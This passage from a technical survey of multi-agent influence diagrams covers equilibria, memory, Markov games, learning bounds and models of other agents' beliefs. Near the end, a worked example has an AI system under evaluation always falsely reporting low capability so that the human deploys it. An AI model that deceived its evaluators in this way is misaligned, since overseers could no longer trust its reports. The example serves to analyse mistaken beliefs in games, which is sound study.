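Absent-mindedness makes exact answers even harder to find. The highway driver's payoff, 1 + 2p − 3p², is quadratic because she uses the same probability twice. With enough absent-mindedness, almost any polynomial can be a payoff. Deciding exactly whether an equilibrium exists is then at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

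Tewolde and colleagues also study a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which, according to causal decision theory, no player gains by changing a choice at one point in the game. Such an equilibrium always exists. With one player, an algorithm can find an approximate one in polynomial time if the permitted error isn't too small. But the player's payoff may be far below the best possible, as the forgetful student's can be.

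### Recommendations from a mediator

Agents on different sides can also share randomness. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a deterministic policy for each agent from a known distribution and recommends it to that agent. Even after learning from its recommendation, no agent can gain by ignoring it. In a MAID, the mediator is an extra chance node with no incoming arrows. The agents' choices remain decision nodes because the agents are free to disobey.

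The arrows out of the mediator's node determine what each agent observes. If recommendations are public, arrows run directly from this node to every decision, so each agent sees the whole draw. If they are private, each agent instead observes an added node that contains only its own part of the draw.

The game of chicken shows why it can matter whether recommendations are private. In one version, two drivers get 2.5 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3, and a crash gives both 0. In every Nash equilibrium, the drivers' expected payoffs add up to 4. A public coin toss between the two equilibria in which only one driver swerves gives each driver 2 on average, but no public recommendation can raise the expected total above 4.

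A mediator who speaks to each driver privately can do better. Half the time it tells both to swerve, and otherwise it tells one driver, chosen at random, to swerve and the other to go straight. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and obeys. A driver told to swerve thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other will swerve too. Swerving is then worth 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2, and going straight is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, so the driver has no reason to disobey. Each driver gets 2.25 on average. If the recommendations were public, drivers who were both told to swerve would each prefer to go straight.

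Fox and colleagues also define a MAID correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator tells an agent the recommended move only when the agent reaches a decision, and only for the decision context that has arisen. In the diagram, each decision has its own recommendation node, with arrows from the mediator and from whatever the agent observes at that decision. An agent who disobeys a recommendation gets no further advice.

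A version of the hiring game with different payoffs illustrates this. Alice is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and she sends Bob one of two signals, neither of which affects her payoff. The job is worth 4 to her if she is hard-working and 6 if she is lazy. Bob gets 10 for hiring a hard worker, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody. If he hires Alice without knowing her type, he gets only 5 on average, and a lazy Alice can copy any signal that a hard-working one would send. In every equilibrium, therefore, Bob hires nobody, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 6. Ordinary correlated equilibria don't help, because Alice learns at the start which signal to send in each case, so a lazy Alice can send the one meant for a hard-working Alice.

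With staggered advice, the mediator secretly picks one of the signals as a password. It tells a hard-working Alice the password and gives a lazy Alice a random signal, which matches the password half the time. It advises Bob to hire only if he receives the password. If Alice sends the password, she is hard-working with probability 2/3, so hiring her is worth 20/3 to Bob, more than the 6 he gets by rejecting her. If she sends the other signal, she must be lazy, so he rejects her. Alice's expected payoff rises to 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 3 = 3.5, and Bob's rises to 6.5.

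This arrangement needs some way to keep the password from Alice when she is lazy. A mediator that can check her temperament could instead report it to Bob, who would then hire only hard workers. Bob would get 8 and Alice would get 2, so he would prefer the report and she would prefer the password.

Staggered advice also makes computation easier. Fox and colleagues (2023) showed that a MAID correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, given sufficient recall and bounded treewidth. At the time, nobody knew whether this was possible for ordinary correlated equilibria in MAIDs.

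### Deciding what to remember

So far the modeller has decided what each agent remembers, but agents can also choose what to record. Suppose the employer in the original hiring game learns about a worker's degree from the application and receives the teacher's reference weeks later, when it has forgotten the degree unless it kept a file. If lazy workers study with probability 0.7, the reference alone is worth 0.4 to the employer, while the reference and the degree together are worth 0.6. Keeping a file on every applicant is therefore worthwhile if each file costs less than 0.2.

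The employer can do better by choosing whom to file. Since 80% of applicants are graduates, it could keep files only on the other 20% and treat a missing file as proof of a degree. The files are then worth keeping at any cost below 1 each. But whoever reads the files must know the filing rule to interpret a missing one, and the best filing rule depends on how the reader will interpret it. Because of this mutual dependence, the employer doesn't have sufficient recall.

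Benthall and Lujan build such choices into a general model, the structural causal decision process, which repeats a causal diagram with decisions and payoffs over time. In one example, a consumer's income has a lasting part and a temporary part, but the consumer sees only the total money available. Without memory, the consumer must judge from this month's total alone whether a good month's income will last. Benthall and Lujan then add a memory that can hold a single 0 or 1, with its own decision rule. Each month the rule sets the new value from the old value and the money available, and the consumer uses it in deciding how much to spend.

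In another version, the consumer keeps a running estimate of the lasting part of their income. Between months, random noise disturbs the estimate, and the consumer chooses the size of that noise, r. Remembering the estimate with noise r lowers utility by 1/r, so halving the noise doubles this loss. The consumer now has three decisions: how to update the estimate, how accurately to remember it and how much to spend. Benthall and Lujan compare this with a firm that pays for cloud storage.

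Benthall and Lujan contrast their model with the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that can't see the full state of its surroundings. Analysts usually assume that such an agent combines everything it has observed into correct beliefs without effort. Benthall and Lujan argue that, because of this assumption, the standard model can't represent a choice about how well to remember. They have so far defined their own model only for a single agent, but a modeller can already add a decision such as the employer's filing to a MAID by drawing a decision node for it and an arrow from the file to Hire.

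## Long interactions and games whose order or options change

Two boats fish in the same lake every month. Each takes a sonar reading, which gives an unreliable estimate of how many fish there are, and then decides whether to fish heavily or lightly. The catches affect both boats' income that month and the stock of fish the next month.

The diagram for this game repeats the drawing of a single month. Each copy is a time slice with seven nodes: the stock, and a reading, a catch and an income for each boat. Within a slice, solid arrows run from the stock to both readings, and from the stock and both catches to both incomes. Three more solid arrows run from each month's stock and two catches to the next month's stock. Two months therefore take 14 nodes and 19 solid arrows.

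Fox and colleagues draw Markov games in much the same way. In a Markov game, a shared state changes over time, with probabilities that depend on the current state and every agent's actions. The agents usually see the state itself, unlike the boats, which see only their readings.

### Who sees whose readings

The information links depend on whether and when the boats share their readings. Suppose each boat remembers its own readings and catches and never sees the other's catches. The boats might keep their readings private, share them a month late or share them at once.

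| | Private | Shared a month late | Shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links into each boat's first catch | own reading | own reading | both readings |
| Links into each boat's second catch | own two readings, own first catch | own two readings, own first catch, other boat's first reading | all four readings, own first catch |
| Total information links | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Contexts for each boat's second catch | 8 | 16 | 32 |

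The number of contexts is based on two possible values for each reading and each catch. Sharing readings a month late adds two arrows to the private diagram, one from each boat's first reading to the other boat's second catch. Sharing them at once adds four more, one from each reading to the other boat's catch in the same month.

Sharing sonar readings can also change which decision rules a boat needs to know. Suppose the boats land their fish at the same harbour, so each sees the other's catch. If readings are private, the first boat has to interpret the second boat's catch as the employer interprets a degree. Heavy fishing suggests that the second boat's sonar showed plenty of fish, but how strongly depends on that boat's rule. If the first boat later learns the second boat's reading, the catch gives no further evidence about how many fish there were. By the s-reachability test, there is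 then no open path from the second boat's first rule to the first boat's second income, so the first boat can ignore that rule. It still has to anticipate what the second boat will do next.

### One rule for every month

If a boat's policy depends on its full history, the number of contexts it must cover grows every month, as it did for the pig breeder with full records. Many models avoid this by giving each agent a memoryless stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step and depends only on what the agent observes at that step. Two probabilities then describe a boat's whole policy, however many months it fishes.

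Fox and colleagues point out that an agent with a stationary policy is absent-minded, like the highway driver, so all its decisions share one rule node in the mechanised graph. They also use shared mechanism nodes for the environment to show that the state changes and produces rewards in the same way at every step.

This can be costly when the game has an end. Suppose a lone boat fishes a full lake for two months. Heavy fishing earns 3 and empties the lake, while light fishing earns 1 and lets it refill. The best plan is to fish lightly and then heavily, which earns 4. A stationary rule cannot treat the second month differently. If the boat fishes heavily with probability p whenever the lake is full, it expects

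3p + (1 − p)(1 + 3p + 1 − p) = 2 + 3p − 2p²,

which is at most 3.125, at p = 3/4.

### Play without an end

If the fishing never stopped, the diagram would need infinitely many slices. Backward induction would have no last decision to start from, and the payoffs might add up to infinity. Fox and colleagues exclude infinite games from their framework.

Modellers usually keep the total finite by discounting, so that each month's income counts, say, 0.9 times as much as the previous month's. If a boat can earn at most 4 a month, all its income after month 60 adds less than 0.08 to the total, so stopping the diagram after 60 slices seems harmless.

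But stopping can change the equilibria. Suppose the lake now refills every month whatever the boats do. Each boat earns 3 if both fish lightly and 1 if both fish heavily. If only one fishes heavily, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. In the endless game, each boat can fish lightly until either one fishes heavily, then fish heavily forever. When both follow this strategy, each gets a total value of 3/0.1 = 30. A boat that fishes heavily from the start gets only 4 + 0.9/0.1 = 13, so both following the strategy is an equilibrium.

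In the 60-month game, both boats fish heavily in the last month because there is no later cooperation to lose. That leaves no cooperation to lose in month 59 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Light fishing is only an approximate equilibrium, because a boat could gain 1 by cheating in month 60, which is worth about 0.002 after discounting.

Fox and colleagues note that some infinite Markov games have no Nash equilibrium in memoryless stationary policies, although one exists if the agents may change their rules from step to step. Whether a stationary equilibrium exists depends largely on how the payoffs are added up over time. Fink proved in 1964 that one always exists if the agents discount future payoffs, everyone sees the state, and the game has finitely many states and actions.

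Benthall and Lujan avoid copying slices altogether in their single-agent model. They keep the diagram of one period and add a discount factor and a rule for which quantities carry over. For a consumer, the savings left at the end of one period, with interest, become the wealth at the start of the next. If the consumer sees the starting state x, its value V(x) satisfies

V(x) = the maximum, over decision rules for one period, of the expected value of [this period's payoff + β × V(next period's x)],

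where β is the discount factor. This is a Bellman equation. It never mentions a final period, so it also covers endless play. It doesn't work as it stands if part of x is hidden, because it would let the consumer choose a different rule for each value of something they cannot see.

The discount factor, β, is a variable in the diagram, so a consumer's patience can change. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, which follows a well-known macroeconomic model, β switches at random between a high and a low value and stays at each for about a lifetime. Economists introduced such differences in patience to explain why wealth is so concentrated, since patient people save more.

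### How the graph limits the data that learning needs

So far, the boats have known how the lake works, but a learning program would have to find out by playing many times. Altabaa and Yang (2024), in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, use a graph to bound how many times it must play.

Altabaa and Yang order all the variables by when they occur and draw an arrow into each one from the earlier variables it directly depends on. For an action, these are the variables that the agent sees. Labels mark which variables are actions and which ones the learner records. The learner must record at least everything that any agent sees, but it may see more than any single agent does. Altabaa and Yang call the model a sequential team if all the agents share a payoff, and a sequential game otherwise.

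They then measure how complicated the environment is:

1. Delete every arrow that ends at an action.
2. Choose a moment, and divide the recorded variables into those before it and those after it.
3. Find the smallest set of earlier variables, recorded or hidden, that d-separates the recorded past from the recorded future.

They call this set the information-structural state. At the start of a month, the current stock of fish separates everything the boats have recorded from everything they will record. If the stock can only be high or low, the set has two possible values, however long the boats have been fishing. Partway through a month, the set may also have to include a catch that one boat has already made, but the set doesn't grow with the number of months.

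Altabaa and Yang's first theorem bounds the rank of a table with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of the observations, given that the agents take the actions listed. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others as weighted sums. It is at most the largest number of values that the separating set can take at any moment.

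The first step deletes all the information links, so the bound is the same whether the boats share their readings immediately, a month late or never. Sharing changes how the boats can use their knowledge and which equilibria they can reach, but it doesn't make the lake harder to model.

Other structures give very different bounds. If each observation depends directly on the entire past, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the game. If it depends only on the last m observations and actions, the exponent is m instead. The bound can also be much smaller when each agent's next state depends only on how many agents are in each state and how many take each action. For 100 agents with two possible states and two actions each, it is then about 41,000, compared with 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, if the agents' states and actions are treated as one combined state.

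Altabaa and Yang use the rank to derive a bound on the number of plays a learner needs. The bound grows as the seventh power of the number of values the separating set can take, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by 128. It also grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and polynomially with the number of variables recorded in one play.

The result requires the next few observations to provide enough information about the separating variables. If sonar readings and incomes hardly depended on the stock, the bound would be very large. Payoffs in this model depend only on what the learner records, so the learner would also have to record the boats' incomes.

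The algorithm behind the bound fits a model to the plays so far, then chooses policies that lead to situations where the model's predictions are most uncertain. Once the uncertainty is small enough, it uses the model to compute a good team policy or an approximate equilibrium. A single program controls all the agents during learning. The bound is on the number of plays, not computing time, and the proof assumes that the program can solve its planning problems, though doing so may be very slow.

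Altabaa and Yang conclude that learning is tractable when the separating set has a modest number of values and intractable otherwise. The bound supports only the claim of tractability, because an upper bound cannot show that learning is hard when the set has many values.

### When earlier moves decide which later moves exist

Altabaa and Yang assume that the order of moves is fixed in advance, and a plain MAID also requires every decision to arise in every play. Many games don't meet these conditions. Suppose two players take turns with a growing pot of money. On each turn, a player either takes most of the pot, which ends the game, or passes. With three turns, the game tree has four endpoints: someone takes the pot on the first, second or third turn, or nobody does.

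A plain diagram has three decision nodes. Each has the options "take" and "pass", plus a dummy value, "no turn", like the exam for graduates. Each player's payoff depends on all three decisions, so its table has 3³ = 27 entries, only four of which can occur. With ten turns, the tree has 11 endpoints, while each payoff table has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries. Koller and Milch warned about this kind of growth, noting that a naive diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree.

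A decision in a MAID also has the same options in every context, so nothing stops a player from choosing the dummy value, "no turn", while the pot is still on the table, unless the modeller adds a penalty to the payoffs. Benthall and Lujan's model instead lists the permitted options for each context, to stop a consumer from spending more than they have. The same method could restrict "no turn" to after the game has ended.

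Koller and Milch suggest making the tables smaller by representing dependences that hold only in some contexts. One way is to replace a table with a small tree of questions. The first question is whether the first player took the pot. If so, the tree gives the payoffs, and if not, the next question is about the second turn. Ten questions and 11 outcomes replace the 59,049 entries. Probability tables for chance nodes can take the same form. However, the graph keeps its arrows, so the payoff still has ten decisions as parents. A test that uses only the graph, such as s-reachability, cannot detect that the later decisions don't matter once somebody has taken the pot.

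Redrawing the diagram can help more. Before each turn, one can add a chance node that shows whether the game is still running and depends only on the previous such node and the previous decision. The agent making each decision observes only this node, and each turn has its own payoff nodes. No dummy value is needed, because the payoffs need not depend on choices made after the game ends. Ten turns then take fewer than 120 table entries, compared with 118,098 for the two naive payoff tables.

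Hammond and colleagues claim that their conversion never produces a diagram larger than the tree. This is compatible with Koller and Milch's warning, which is about naive diagrams with complete tables. A diagram need not be larger than the tree if it has one node for each group of positions that concern the same move, and its tables list only the combinations of values that occur in the tree. Every row then corresponds to at least one position or endpoint, so the diagram cannot have more rows than the tree has positions and endpoints. In the ten-turn game, each payoff table has 11 rows. If a program must store complete tables, the exponential growth returns.

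### When the order depends on earlier choices

Earlier choices can also change the order of what follows. Suppose the employer in the hiring game can ask for a teacher's reference, set a test, do both in either order, or do neither. The reference may affect whether the employer then sets a test, and the test may affect whether the employer then asks for a reference, so a diagram with arrows for both possibilities would contain a cycle.

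A plain diagram therefore needs generic nodes for the first check, its result, the second check and its result. Each check can be the reference, the test or nothing, and each result can be favourable, unfavourable or missing. The hiring decision then has 3⁴ = 81 contexts, but only 13 can occur: one with no checks, four with one check and eight with both.

Jensen, Nielsen and Shenoy introduced sequential influence diagrams in 2006 to handle such problems for a single decision-maker. One kind of arrow shows what depends on what, as in an ordinary influence diagram, and a second kind shows what can happen next, with a label that states the condition. The reference and the test keep their own nodes, and an arrow to the test might carry the label "if the employer sets a test". The diagram needs no dummy values for impossible sequences, because no path whose conditions are met leads to them.

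### Information without a fixed order

In 1971, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen introduced the intrinsic model, which describes what each agent can know, without specifying who moves when. In *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022) turn it into a general way of representing games.

An agent in this model makes a single decision, and a player with several decisions controls several agents. A configuration specifies everything that happens, namely the state of nature and one action for each agent. Each agent's information divides all the configurations into groups, and before acting the agent cannot distinguish between configurations in the same group. Its strategy must therefore choose the same action for every configuration in a group.

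The hiring game's eight configurations are the outcomes in its payoff table. The worker's information divides them by temperament into two groups of four, and the employer's divides them by degree. Neither division specifies an order of moves, but the employer's information depends on the worker's action and the worker's doesn't depend on the employer's, so the worker can move first and the employer cannot. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) makes the same point about games with a leader and a follower. Describing a game by its information also avoids the arbitrary order that a tree requires for simultaneous moves.

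This freedom makes it possible to describe games in which the agents' strategies don't determine a single outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the other's choice of heads or tails before choosing. If both copy what they see, they could consistently both choose heads or both choose tails. If Alice copies and Bob does the opposite, no outcome is consistent. Heymann and colleagues call a game playable if every combination of strategies gives exactly one outcome in every state of nature. They prove that in a playable game no agent's information depends on its own action.

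Witsenhausen also defined causality, a stronger condition that implies playability. It requires an order of moves in which each agent's information depends only on nature and on the agents who have already moved. The order may differ from one configuration to another.

For example, suppose both players see a coin toss that decides who goes first. If it lands heads, Alice moves first and Bob sees her move, and if it lands tails, Bob moves first and Alice sees his. Alice's information has three groups: heads, tails with Bob choosing left, and tails with Bob choosing right. Bob's has the same form with the roles reversed. This game is causal, although no single order of moves fits both results of the toss.

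A tree can represent the game easily, with a different player moving after each result. A MAID with one decision for each player cannot, because Alice's decision would need an arrow from Bob's and Bob's would need one from Alice's. The modeller has to split each decision in two, one for moving first and one for moving second, and then either add dummy values or ignore the decisions that don't arise. In the product form, Alice and Bob still have one decision each.

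The product form also allows infinitely many options. Heymann and colleagues give an example in which one person offers another any share of a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. They also use the framework to extend Kuhn's theorem about perfect recall and mixed policies to games with continuous choices. The disadvantage is that, unlike the missing arrows in a diagram, a division of all the configurations doesn't show which probabilistic dependences are absent. Ten agents with two options each already have 1,024 configurations, not counting the states of nature.

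In some playable games, the players' decisions cannot be put in any order. Witsenhausen constructed one, which Heymann and colleagues illustrate with a story. Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each must extend either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. If two people's hands meet, the third hears a clap and may use it to decide which hand to extend.

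The game counts as playable because every combination of strategies gives exactly one consistent outcome. But the causality condition excludes it, because each player's information depends on what the other two do, so nobody can go first. People therefore cannot actually play the game, and an acyclic diagram with one decision for each player cannot represent it.

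## When agents disagree about the game or about each other

A plain MAID assumes that every agent has the same, correct diagram and that this is common knowledge. Suppose the worker in the hiring game wrongly thinks the employer ignores education. The worker then never studies, because a degree would only lower their payoff. The employer knows the true game, expects hard workers to study, and hires only graduates. As a result, the worker is never hired and both agents get 0, compared with 1.5 and 2 in the equilibrium where hard workers study.

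This outcome isn't an equilibrium of the true game, because a hard worker would gain 3 by studying. It isn't an equilibrium of the game the worker imagines either, because an employer who can't see education can't hire only graduates. To predict the outcome, an analyst needs both diagrams and must know which agent believes which.

Mistakes about another agent's beliefs can matter even if nobody is wrong about the game. Suppose both agents know that the employer looks at education, but the employer thinks the worker doesn't know this. The employer then has no reason to treat a degree as a sign of hard work. If it assumes that both kinds of worker enrol by accident equally often, it rejects graduates.

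Harsanyi's method, which represents uncertainty about a game as an unobserved variable within it, covers only some of these cases. It requires a common prior, meaning that all the agents start from the same probability distribution and update it on what they observe. Two agents can then disagree only if they have observed different things.

### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, draw a separate MAID, called a block, for each mental model of the situation that an agent might use to make a decision, and link the blocks into a network. A chance node called a Mod node gives one agent's probability that a particular decision will be made using a particular block. The decision's owner works out the best choice if the decision is a decision node in that block, and follows a fixed rule if it is a chance node.

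Their main example is a baseball game. Alice manages the batting team and can tell a runner to try to steal a base. Bob manages the pitching team and can call a pitch-out, which makes it easier to throw the runner out. They decide simultaneously. Experts have publicly advised Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out. Each manager thinks the other will follow this advice with probability 0.7 and choose the best response to their own beliefs with probability 0.3. In fact, both ignore the experts.

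The network has three blocks. In the top-level block, which represents reality, both managers choose freely. In the second, Alice always steals, and in the third, Bob always pitches out. Bob's Mod node for Alice's decision assigns probability 0.7 to the block in which she always steals and 0.3 to the top-level block.

If Alice's team is leading, a runner who tries to steal during a pitch-out is thrown out with probability 0.8, which costs Alice 60. Otherwise she gains 110. Her expected payoff is 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 110 = −26. The other payoffs follow in the same way, and Bob's are the negatives of hers:

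| Alice's expected payoff when her team leads | Bob pitches out | Bob doesn't pitch out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals | −26 | −4 |
| Alice doesn't steal | 10 | 0 |

Stealing is worse for Alice whatever Bob does, so she never steals. Bob expects a steal with probability 0.7, so he values pitching out at 0.7 × 26 − 0.3 × 10 = 15.2 and not pitching out at 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. He therefore pitches out and loses 10 because Alice doesn't steal. If he had known that Alice would ignore the experts, he would not have pitched out and would have lost nothing.

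Gal and Pfeffer report a different solution, in which Alice steals with probability 0.56 and Bob pitches out with probability 0.47. The payoffs they print can't produce these figures, because no belief about Bob would make stealing worthwhile.

### What an agent should do and what it will do

Each decision in a network has two strategies. The best-response strategy is what the agent should do, given the beliefs in the decision's block. The actually played strategy is what the agent will do, which may come from another block. In the baseball example the two are the same, because each manager is certain about their own way of deciding. They differ when an agent has a Mod node that gives some probability that the agent itself will use another block.

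Suppose that hard workers study with probability 0.9 and lazy workers with probability 0.7, and that the employer can interview graduates for free. Interviews go well for 80% of hard workers and 40% of lazy ones. The employer's best-response strategy after an interview is to hire only the graduates who did well, which would give it 0.75 per graduate on average. But the employer knows that it takes a liking to everyone it meets, so its actually played strategy is to hire them all, which would give it −0.375. It should therefore interview no one and reject all graduates.

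In Gal and Pfeffer's example, a toothpaste company knows that advertising will make it too optimistic about sales. The company may do better not to advertise if advertising would lead it to produce too much.

To solve a network, one converts it into a single large MAID and finds a Nash equilibrium of that MAID. Each decision in each block becomes a decision node for the best response and a set of chance nodes for what each agent thinks will be chosen. The Mod node determines which block's strategy each chance node copies. Everything that follows from a decision needs a separate copy for each agent, because agents who expect different choices expect different consequences. If the network has b blocks and n agents, the large MAID is at most b × n times as large as a single block.

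A MAID can therefore represent everything a network can, but the network is much easier to read, because the large MAID doesn't distinguish nodes about the world from nodes about an agent's beliefs about the world. Networks can also be exponentially smaller than Bayesian games, the form in which economists usually write Harsanyi's method. A Bayesian game puts everything an agent privately knows or believes into a single "type". In poker, a type would include both a player's cards and the player's opinion of how often an opponent bluffs. A network represents the cards as observations and the opinion as a choice of block.

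Blocks can also represent different beliefs about facts. In another baseball example, Bob thinks that the runner is slow and assigns a probability of 0.8 to Alice thinking that the runner is fast. The two blocks have the same graph but different tables for the runner's speed. Gal and Pfeffer present this as a way to do without a common prior, whereas Foxabbott and colleagues describe these networks as assuming one. Gal and Pfeffer seem to be right, because nothing requires the two tables to come from a common prior. However, the large MAID does have a single probability distribution, and it represents the disagreement with two separate nodes for the same runner's speed.

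### Guessing and second-guessing at rock-paper-scissors

The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, and programs that played this way finished in the middle of a computer tournament. The winning program, Iocaine Powder, tried to predict its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were predicting its own.

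Gal and Pfeffer built a network on the same idea. Suppose an algorithm predicts from past moves that Alice will play rock. If she does, Bob should play paper. If she anticipates this, she will play scissors, so Bob should play rock. If she anticipates that too, she will play paper. Alice's three levels of reasoning cover all three moves, so more levels would add no new predictions. Bob's program estimates the probability of each level, updates the estimates after every round and plays the best response.

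The program played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten best contestants from the tournament, and won every match. It did best against programs that looked for patterns in its play and predicted a single next move.

The experiment's conditions differed from the tournament's. Gal and Pfeffer limited the opponents to the last 100 rounds of history, though their own program used only four. They also stopped Iocaine Powder from returning to equilibrium play when it was losing, because their program couldn't learn anything about an opponent's reasoning from random moves. The experiment is good evidence that the program could work out how its opponents reasoned, but it doesn't show that the program would have beaten Iocaine Powder at full strength.

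### One agent's model of another

An interactive dynamic influence diagram, or I-DID, represents the problem from one agent's point of view. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes it as an alternative to game-theoretic modelling. Solving an I-DID gives a best response to the agent's beliefs about others rather than an equilibrium. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, prefer this approach because a game may have several equilibria and other agents may behave in ways that no equilibrium predicts.

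The diagram has a hexagonal node whose values are candidate models of the other agent. Each model specifies what the other agent believes, what it can do and observe, and what it wants. Solving each model separately shows what that kind of agent would do. The results fill in the probability table for the other agent's action, which becomes a chance node, leaving an ordinary influence diagram with one decision-maker.

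Suppose the employer has two candidate models of the worker. In the first, the worker wants the job and expects the employer to hire only graduates, so they study only if they are hard-working. In the second, the worker enjoys university and always studies. If the employer gives the second model a probability of 0.4, then a graduate is hard-working with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71, and the employer should hire graduates. If the second model's probability were above 2/3, the employer should reject graduates. Seeing a degree also raises the employer's probability that the worker enjoys university from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

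A candidate model may itself contain a hexagon with models of the first agent. Each nested model is one level lower than the model that contains it, down to level 0, where a model is either an ordinary influence diagram or a fixed probability distribution over the agent's actions. The worker models above are at level 0 because they treat the employer's rule as a fact about the world, so the employer's diagram is at level 1.

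### Why the models multiply

In a long interaction, the other agent learns too. Zeng and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. At each step, an agent opens a door or listens. It hears a growl from the left or the right, and either silence or a creak from one of the doors, which suggests the other agent has opened it. All these observations are unreliable.

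The second agent can hear 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of sounds. The first agent doesn't know which combination the second has heard, so one model of the second agent becomes six after one step, each with different beliefs about the tiger. After two steps there may be 36, and after ten more than 60 million. The number grows even faster if several actions are equally good for the modelled agent. In general, each step can multiply the number of models by the number of actions times the number of observations.

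Many of these models make the same predictions. Two models are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same solution, and Zeng and Doshi prove that keeping just one of them, with their combined probability, doesn't change the first agent's best policy. Their method also avoids creating most of the duplicates. For example, suppose three models put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. In all three, the other agent listens first. Ignoring the creaks, it could hear a growl from either side, which gives six updated models. Only three of them differ in what the agent would do next, so the method creates only three.

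An exact version must solve every initial model. A faster version skips any model whose beliefs are close enough to those of one it has already solved. In Zeng and Doshi's experiments, the faster version was about ten times as fast as an earlier method, with a similar loss in decision quality. They also tried merging all models that choose the same action at the current step, even if they would act differently later. This leaves at most three groups in the tiger game, however long it lasts, but the resulting policy is usually only approximately optimal.

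### Behaviour that no candidate predicts

Merging candidate models doesn't help if the hexagonal model node never contained the right one. An employer whose candidate models all assume that workers study only to get a job will misread a worker who enjoys university, however many graduates it meets. Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improved decisions for unknown behaviours in interactive dynamic influence diagrams*, call behaviour outside the candidate models a long-term challenge for I-DIDs. One can add more models, but this makes the diagram harder to solve.

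Recent work generates candidates from records of what the other agent has done. *Variational Auto-Encoder Based Solutions to Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cuts a long record of actions and observations into short sequences and combines them into policy trees, which specify the agent's next action after each observation. The trees have gaps because the record doesn't show how the agent would have responded to things it never observed. A neural network learns from the incomplete trees and produces complete ones, including some new variations. The program then keeps the trees that are most varied, or those with the least uncertainty about each action.

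Pan and colleagues tested this on the tiger game and on a chase between two drones, in which one tries to catch the other before it reaches a safe house. An agent with ten generated models generally earned more than an agent with six models taken from past behaviour. For plans of four steps, generating ten trees took about 5 seconds in the tiger game, compared with 32 for the standard method, and 42 seconds in the chase, compared with 407. The standard method was faster for plans of three steps.

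In each test, the other agent's true behaviour came from a set of candidate models. The results therefore show that better candidates lead to better decisions, but provide weaker evidence about behaviour unlike anything in the set. The method also needs enough data on past behaviour to learn from. In *Generative Methods for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Pan, Xiang and colleagues identify the shortage of such data as the next problem.

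Learning about other agents is harder still if they change how they make decisions. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, note that early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid this difficulty. An agent inside an I-DID can change its beliefs and so its actions, but only in ways its model already allows.

### Diagrams that include beliefs about diagrams

Foxabbott and colleagues keep the point of view of an outside analyst, who may know that an agent is mistaken. Their incomplete-information MAID has a set of subjective diagrams, one of which is marked as true. Each diagram consists of a MAID and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the set. Agents know their own beliefs, so an agent gives positive probability only to diagrams in which it has those same beliefs. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the true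 diagram.

In their example, a human evaluates an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI observes its capability and reports it as "high" or "low", truthfully or not. The human then decides whether to deploy the AI. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise, and the human gets 0 for not deploying it. The human is testing for honesty and can see the AI's true capability. The AI wrongly thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and can see only the report. It also thinks the human shares this view of the game.

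| | True game | Game the AI imagines |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | capability and report | report only |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Chance of deployment if the AI is truthful | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of deployment if the AI always reports "low" | 0.9 | 1 |

The last two rows assume that the human makes the best choice in each game. In the imagined game, a human who always hears "low" learns nothing from the report. Deploying the AI is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the human deploys it every time. If the AI were truthful, the human would not deploy it when its capability was high.

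The AI therefore always reports "low" and expects deployment to be certain. The real human sees that the report is false one time in ten and refuses, so the chance of deployment is 0.9. Truthful reports would have raised it to 1. The AI's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the human's is 0.9, instead of 1 for each.

### Why no common prior fits

The example needs only two subjective diagrams, one true and one imagined. In the true diagram, the human is certain that the true diagram is correct, and the AI is certain that the imagined one is. In the imagined diagram, both agents are certain that the imagined diagram is correct. The two diagrams can represent an endless series of beliefs about beliefs because each can refer to itself and to the other.

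The agents' beliefs cannot come from a common prior. If they did, the prior probability of the true diagram would equal the AI's average belief in it, which is 0 because the AI gives that diagram probability 0 in both cases. But the human is certain of the true diagram, and no observation can turn a prior probability of 0 into certainty.

Agents without a common prior are not unusual. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a standard textbook result that the belief systems with a common prior form a set of measure zero among all possible ones. Roughly, this means that beliefs picked at random would almost never be consistent with a common prior. Assuming one needs a justification, though it may be reasonable for agents who have learned about the world from similar evidence.

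### Why Nash equilibrium gives odd predictions

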